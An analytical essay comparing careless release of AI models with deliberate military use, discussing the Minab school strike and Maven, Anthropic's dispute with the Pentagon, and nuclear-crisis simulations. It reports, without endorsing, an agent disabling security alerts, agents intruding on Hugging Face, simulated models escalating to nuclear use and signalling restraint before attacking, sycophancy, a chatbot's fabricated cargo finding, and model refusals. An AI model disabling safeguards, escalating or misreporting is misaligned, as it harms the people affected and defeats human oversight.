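Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979. A maintenance tag, harmless in itself, covered the lights that showed the position of some valves, so the operators did not notice that an important valve was closed.

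In a similar case in October 2026, an agent turned off OpenAI's security alerts after an employee told it not to send messages. The instruction and the alerts were both reasonable, but the combination led the agent to disable a safeguard.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits Perrow's theory only partly. Several choices combined to cause it, but OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. The intrusion is closer to the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which NASA launched a space shuttle despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws and all the crew died.

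Some organisations manage dangerous systems with very few serious accidents, for example on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. Their leaders take safety seriously, and their staff can report problems without fear of punishment. They also guard against alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to warnings because they see so many. This fatigue may help explain why OpenAI let its hacking test continue in June.

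If Perrow is right, developers should expect some escapes and be ready to stop them quickly. The record of safer organisations suggests better management can also prevent many of them. Developers can act on both ideas. Staged release, for instance, loosens the coupling by giving people time to notice a fault before the next step. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 but not with the faulty GPT-4o update.

### The comparison with laboratory leaks

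In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, causing at least 66 confirmed deaths. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, investigators blamed a failure to follow procedures and poor maintenance of the safety equipment. The state-run laboratory faced little competitive pressure.

Like biological laboratories, AI developers may deliberately work with something dangerous in order to understand it. Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and OpenAI did something similar when it trained a copy of gpt-oss for harmful uses. In both fields, a leak can injure people who had no say in the work. Sverdlovsk also shows that ordinary carelessness around something very dangerous can cause a serious leak, even without an enemy or a race.

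Leaked weights also differ from anthrax spores in important ways. Weights do nothing until someone runs them on suitable hardware, whereas spores can infect anyone who breathes them in. People can copy weights perfectly and indefinitely, while anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. A leaked model may also have good uses, such as helping defenders find and fix flaws in their own software. A contagious virus would be a closer match for copied weights, though it spreads without anyone choosing to pass it on.

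The comparison with the spores is weakest for models that stay on the developer's computers, because the developer can shut them down, as OpenAI could with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody could recover the spores once they were released. If a model copied itself onto other people's machines, its developer could no longer shut it down.

Thalidomide is a better comparison than Sverdlovsk for a premature launch. Companies sold the drug for morning sickness before anyone knew that it caused severe birth defects. Better containment would not have helped, since the companies wanted the drug to reach the public. Hendrycks and colleagues use the case to argue for introducing new technology slowly, because some harms take years to appear.

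### What the 2026 consensus documents say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise when AI spreads widely through society. It discusses open weights under risk management and does not treat release as a separate category of risk.

Its most relevant finding for launch decisions is an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Fast development can also push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. These findings weaken the defence that a model was ready because it had passed its tests.

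The report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not qualify, since OpenAI could still stop its agents. It would fit better under the broader category of malfunctions, although the company's slow response did as much damage as the agents' behaviour.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries helped write, focuses more on how companies respond. It argues that the danger from a worrying discovery depends largely on whether the company acts on it or plays it down. It also says that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and calls for research into why companies failed to use them.

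The contributors recommend searching broadly for unknown problems before launch and releasing models gradually, following the example of clinical trials. They also say developers should test what people could do by retraining a model for harm before publishing its weights. They note that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly independent agents. The release would be intentional even if nobody wanted the consequences, so this case again has features of both accident and misuse.

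The Singapore Consensus treats internal deployment as a separate problem. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so their staff may gradually lose track of how their own safeguards work. Outside authorities often know little about internal use, and the law is unclear. The paper proposes secure ways for authorities to monitor the internal use of models above certain thresholds. This monitoring would depend less on what a company's leaders had noticed than the summaries required by California and New York do.

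Researchers can agree on research priorities without estimating which danger is greatest. RAND asked its experts whether particular attackers could carry out particular thefts, not whether a theft was more likely than a premature launch. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. The polling is relevant to releasing a model with hacking skills, but it does not show how experts would rank accidental release against deliberate misuse or war.

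## Careless release compared with deliberate military use

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using an AI-enabled system called Maven to help select its targets. No accidental or premature release of a model is known to have killed a comparable number of people. Careless release could still become the greater danger, because it can give a harmful ability to many people who are under no one's command.

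### Maven and the pace of the war

The Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data sources so that commanders can plan and coordinate operations. The American software company Palantir built it under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The system uses Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to suggest targets, rank them by importance and match weapons to them.

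O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By 6 April the total had reportedly reached 13,000. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

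A faster pace produces more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose military records wrongly list 1 civilian building among every 500 targets. A force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit such a building about once every ten days, and may learn from the first mistake before making the second. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit two on the first day.

### The strike on the school

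The basic facts are well supported. Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. On 17 September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had carried out the strike. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

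The explanation of how it happened depends mainly on anonymous officials. Those who described the Pentagon's inquiry to reporters listed several failures:

- The main targeting database still classified the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a separate system.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to check targets.
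- Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.
- Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.
- Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one.

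This account is detailed, but several of the articles that repeat it draw on the same Bloomberg reporting, so their agreement adds little support. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing published so far shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. GZERO Media argued that people now tend to blame AI when something goes wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it.

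The original mistake was an outdated record, which could have misled people without any AI. When an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it only copies what the military already does. The officials' account of Minab fits this description, because Maven helped move a false record quickly towards a decision while some of its users thought it was also checking the record.

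### What Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon have said

Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. This suggests that such a check was possible, though it doesn't show that the earlier version was defective.

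Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He called the strike terrible but thought it had not violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether this principle had been followed without knowing how the military had used Claude. That seems right. Even if a person did approve the strike, the principle includes no requirement for how long that person must have or what they must check.

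The Pentagon began its formal investigation in March. Officials said in September that it had been almost complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported on one attempt to obtain them in July. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released them.

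The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. The mission wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", as quoted in The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War*. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case for its finding of war crimes. The Pentagon's report could help settle the matter, since recklessness depends on what the people involved knew.

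### Comparing the two dangers

| | Careless release | Deliberate military use |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm so far | Deaths alleged in lawsuits over GPT-4o; intrusions at Hugging Face and an Australian government portal | More than 150 deaths at Minab alone, with AI's share of the blame disputed |
| Worst plausible harm | A pandemic or vast cyberattack, started by someone using a leaked model or by a model nobody controls | Nuclear war |
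| Number of actors | Potentially anyone with suitable computers, once the weights are public | Armed forces, including those of nine nuclear-armed states |
| Oversight | Company rules, courts and a few new laws | Commanders, military lawyers, legislators and the laws of war, often in secret |
| Reversibility | None for copied weights; good for access to a hosted model | Commanders can stop using a system, but cannot undo a strike |
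| Intent to harm | None by the developer; sometimes by users | Yes towards military targets, usually not towards civilians |

The evidence of harm so far is clearly stronger for military use than for careless release. The courts have not decided whether GPT-4o caused any of the deaths in the lawsuits, and nobody has traced a death to the LLaMA leak. A military operation undoubtedly killed the children at Minab, though it remains unclear how many would have lived if the planners had not used AI.

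The worst cases are harder to compare because neither has happened. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that a model altered for harm could outscore experts on some written questions about biological threats, but producing a weapon takes much more than answering questions. Nuclear weapons already exist and some are ready to launch, but it is uncertain whether AI makes their use more likely.

In principle, the military has better oversight. Intelligence analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review an American strike, while nobody oversees someone using a downloaded model until a crime is discovered. But outsiders have learned much more about the worst accidents at AI companies than about the military's. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after discovering it and published a technical report the next month. According to the officials who described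 the Minab inquiry, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but nine months later the Pentagon had published nothing. State AI laws do not fill this gap in disclosure, because their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude the federal government's lawful activity.

### The argument that careless release is worse

People who worry most about careless release can argue that a release gives many people a capability, that nobody commands how they use it, and that the release may be impossible to reverse. An army with the same capability is one organisation under one command, and its leaders can order it to stop.

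The first premise is true of published weights, but someone who has a model can't necessarily cause a disaster with it. Suppose a million people can run a model and ten of them want to cause mass deaths. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without the model, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. If the model raises each attacker's chance to 1%, the expected number rises to 0.1. These figures are invented, but they show that the danger depends on both how much the model helps attackers and how many people have it.

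The second premise needs more qualification. Nobody can order the holders of leaked weights to stop, but a company that hosts a model can shut it down, as Anthropic did worldwide with Claude Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. A chain of command is also useful only when the commanders have accurate information and good intentions. At Minab it worked in that people approved the target and crews carried out the order, but the result was still a disaster. A government can also use its control to order an atrocity, which a scattered group of hobbyists would find much harder to organise.

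The third premise holds for released weights, because nobody can recall the copies. It mostly fails for models that stay on a developer's computers. For example, OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o within days and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could not undo harm that had already happened, just as a commander cannot undo a missile strike.

All three premises were true of LLaMA, and very little happened. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the model is capable enough for its misuse to be catastrophic. No openly available model has clearly reached that point. But open-weight models are catching up with frontier models, and in February Anthropic already could not rule out that its best public model might help with weapons of mass destruction. The argument therefore works much better as a warning about the next few years than as a description of the last seven.

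### The argument that military use is worse

The opposite argument is that deliberate military use is worse than careless release, because armed forces use AI systems to kill, have already done so on a large scale, and keep much of the evidence secret. AI could also contribute to a nuclear war, which would be worse than almost anything a leaked model could do today.

A weapon is more likely than a chatbot to kill someone, but Maven is not itself a weapon, and Claude is a general-purpose model that most people use for office work or programming. A deadly purpose makes harm more frequent, but it should also make harm easier to anticipate. Armies know that bombs are dangerous and have lawyers and procedures for that reason, whereas OpenAI did not test for the fault that made GPT-4o harmful.

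The premise about scale is stronger, though not all of the 13,000 targets in Iran are evidence of harm by AI, because the United States fought large air campaigns long before it had Maven. As with an open-weight model, the relevant measure is marginal risk, which here means the deaths that would not have occurred without the system. Nobody has published an estimate of those deaths.

Some evidence suggests that the number is above zero. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. By July, Central Command had reportedly told Washington that its list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked of a thousand targets, "are they the right targets?" Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, however, said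 in March that AI helped leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react. Better intelligence could in principle save civilians, but Lewis said that nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse unless the military systematically checks the results of its strikes.

The strike on the school in Minab supports the premise about secrecy, since the public learned most of what it knows about the strike from journalists, satellite images, UN investigators and anonymous officials. Some secrecy is reasonable during a war because details about targeting could help the enemy. But it is hard to see why that would require withholding the whole explanation for a strike when the world has already seen images from the school.

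Deliberate military use has so far done more harm than careless release, and that will probably remain true while the war continues. Which will do more harm in the future depends mostly on how soon a freely available model will substantially help someone cause mass deaths, and on how much AI raises the chance of nuclear war. Nobody has measured either of these well.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

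In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, used a simulation to study the second question. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint and then attack. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

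At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Large-scale nuclear attacks on an enemy's homeland were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever surrendered or gave way to its opponent, even when losing badly. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down.

These results are a good reason not to let a language model make nuclear decisions, but they are a poor estimate of how likely a nuclear war is. There were only 21 games, all fictional, with no lives at stake. A model trained on novels and war games may escalate a fictional crisis because such stories usually build to a climax. The choice of scenarios, prompts and available actions can also affect how often the models escalate, and Payne did not have human leaders play the same games for comparison. All three models are well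 behind the best ones available by December.

No government is known to have given a language model the role the models had in the simulation. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could more plausibly contribute to escalation by giving false information to the people making that decision.

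In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to a CNN investigation summarised in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

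One of CNN's sources said the episode had "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since China might have responded to a boarding with protests rather than force, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. But the episode is better evidence than the simulation in one respect, because real officials nearly acted on a real error. The standard format probably made matters worse by making a chatbot's guess look like checked intelligence.

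Careless release, like deliberate military use, could contribute to nuclear escalation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, many experts assumed that a foreign government was responsible. If a leaked or escaped model broke into a military network during a crisis, the victim might make the same assumption and retaliate against the wrong country.

### Scharre and Danzig on rushed deployment

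The two dangers also overlap because armed forces can put AI into service too early. *Killer Apps* (2019), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, centres on this problem. Scharre feared that belief in an AI arms race would lead every country to rush unsafe systems into use. He thought this was a greater danger than losing the race, which worried many officials.

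He reasons that an AI system can work well in tests and then behave unpredictably in new conditions, which are common in war. An enemy will also try to deceive the system. Good testing takes time, but a military that believes its rivals are about to field something similar will be tempted to skip some of it. Each country then has less reliable weapons than it would have chosen without the competition, and none is safer. This is close to the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with armed forces in place of companies.

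In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre added that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the traditional sense. Low spending does not defeat his argument, because a country can cut corners without spending very much. But counting budgets or weapons will not reveal whether a military has cut corners, so one has to look at what it tested and what it left out.

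Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, reached a similar conclusion in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security. He accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but argued that superiority does not guarantee security. Complex and unfamiliar systems will sometimes have accidents, produce unexpected effects or be sabotaged. Deterrence, which works by discouraging enemies from attacking, does not help with these problems. New technology also spreads to other countries, some of which will have lower safety standards, and an accident there may do harm everywhere.

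Danzig doubted that keeping a person "in the loop" would solve the problem. People who approve a machine's recommendation often depend on machines for the information they would need to reject it, and they have less time as operations speed up. He therefore recommended that military planners prepare for accidents and discuss with both rivals and allies how to prevent them.

Scharre and Danzig are persuasive about the incentives, but they wrote before armed forces used language models on a large scale. A supporter of faster adoption could reply that a military that waits for perfect evidence may lose soldiers whom a better system would have saved, or face an enemy that did not wait. Neither Scharre nor Danzig denies this. The two sides disagree mostly about how often haste produces a lasting advantage rather than a short lead before everyone else adopts the same untested tools.

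### Was the use of Maven at Minab premature?

The standard for a premature release can also apply to a military deployment, with the armed forces in the developer's place.

Considerable evidence suggests that the safeguards were inadequate in February. The staff using Maven did not agree on what it checked. Palantir was able to add a review of old intelligence within months of the strike, so the military could perhaps have asked for one earlier. Lewis said that militaries rarely request features that protect civilians, and so do not get them. The Pentagon also cut the people who might have questioned a target while making Maven central to its operations. A developer that expanded a model's powers while dismissing most of its safety team would face the same criticism.

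One argument against calling the military's use of Maven premature is that Shanahan's project had existed since 2017 and the military had used versions of it for years. The wrong classification was in the database before Maven used it, and the 2019 warning never reached that database. It is also unclear whether a civilian-protection team would have noticed the school. If the Pentagon's report eventually shows that the target would have passed the older, slower process too, AI made little difference.

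On the present evidence, the software was probably ready for some uses, but the military was not ready to use it at this speed with so few checks. That makes the deployment premature, but saying that a premature AI system caused the deaths would overstate the case.

Minab supports Danzig's argument more clearly than Scharre's. A person reportedly made the final decision, but that did not help, as Danzig had warned. The hurry in the final days came from the administration's wish to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Any army planning a surprise attack might have felt that pressure, with or without a rival in AI. Scharre's argument fits the wider adoption of AI better. In January, Hegseth announced a strategy to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers, partly out of concern that the United States could fall behind China.

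The ship incident is an easier case. The Pentagon was making AI available to about three million staff at every level of secrecy, yet experts told CNN that the government had no single standard for verifying the tools' output, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. Danzig may have been slightly too pessimistic, since officials did stop the operation once they had a reason to look, though with very little time left. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

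### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Before Anthropic fell out with the military, it was one of several AI companies with Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million, and the government had cleared Claude for classified work through Palantir and Amazon, according to Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran*. Early in 2026 Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow any lawful military use of its models. Amodei refused two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. He argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which amounts to a claim that deploying them in such weapons would be premature.

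President Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The armed forces nevertheless used Claude in the attack on Iran that followed almost immediately. On 3 March Hegseth formally named Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep the company's products out of its contracts. Anthropic challenged both decisions in court, and the courts issued conflicting rulings.

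| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Decision | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| View of the motive | Illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | A response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

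The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had reasonable concerns. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the government's evidence included a case in which Claude declined to help researchers at one agency, and another in which Anthropic objected that its terms of use prohibited an operation the Pentagon was considering. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

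The Pentagon's worry about refusals is sensible, because a military would not want a system that might stop working when its supplier disapproved of an operation. But that is a better reason to choose another supplier than to call Anthropic a security risk. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the company had already resolved the refusals that the court cited. The Pentagon's continued use of Claude in the war further weakens its case, although replacing the system mid-campaign would also have been risky.

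Anthropic's two limits were narrow, and neither would have prevented Minab. A person approved the strikes, so Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon. To reduce harm of that kind, a developer would have to set conditions on how people review recommendations and have some way to check that those conditions are met. Amodei has said that Anthropic had no access to such information. In this respect, a classified deployment is like a release of weights, because the developer can no longer see what people do with its model.

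Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

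### How public release supplies armed forces

If a developer refuses to supply a military, other developers can take its place. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists some of the agreements that followed. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made their own arrangements in May. A refusal therefore limits what the armed forces can do only if the company's model is much better than the others, or if its competitors set the same conditions.

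Armed forces also benefit from models that developers made for the general public. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal AI tools were mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick". The faults of a consumer product can therefore reach an intelligence office along with its abilities. A tendency to invent facts may waste a student's time, but in the report on the Chinese ship a similar fault nearly led to an armed boarding. Sycophancy would be similarly dangerous if an analyst already suspected a cargo and the chatbot agreed too readily.

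Published weights are the easiest source of a model for armed forces that cannot obtain a contract with a developer. A licence that forbids military use may not stop them, as the allegations about Chinese use of Meta's models suggest. A government could also use a leaked model, which would come without a licence. Governments have hardware and specialists that most private users lack, so armed forces are among those best placed to exploit a careless release.

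Restricting access to a model does not prevent military use. The US National Security Agency was already using Claude Mythos Preview in April, when most of the world had no access to it. This may have been a good decision, since the agency also helps protect American systems. But it means that part of the Defense Department can use a model that is too dangerous for public release, while fewer outsiders can test it and the public has no record of how it is used there.
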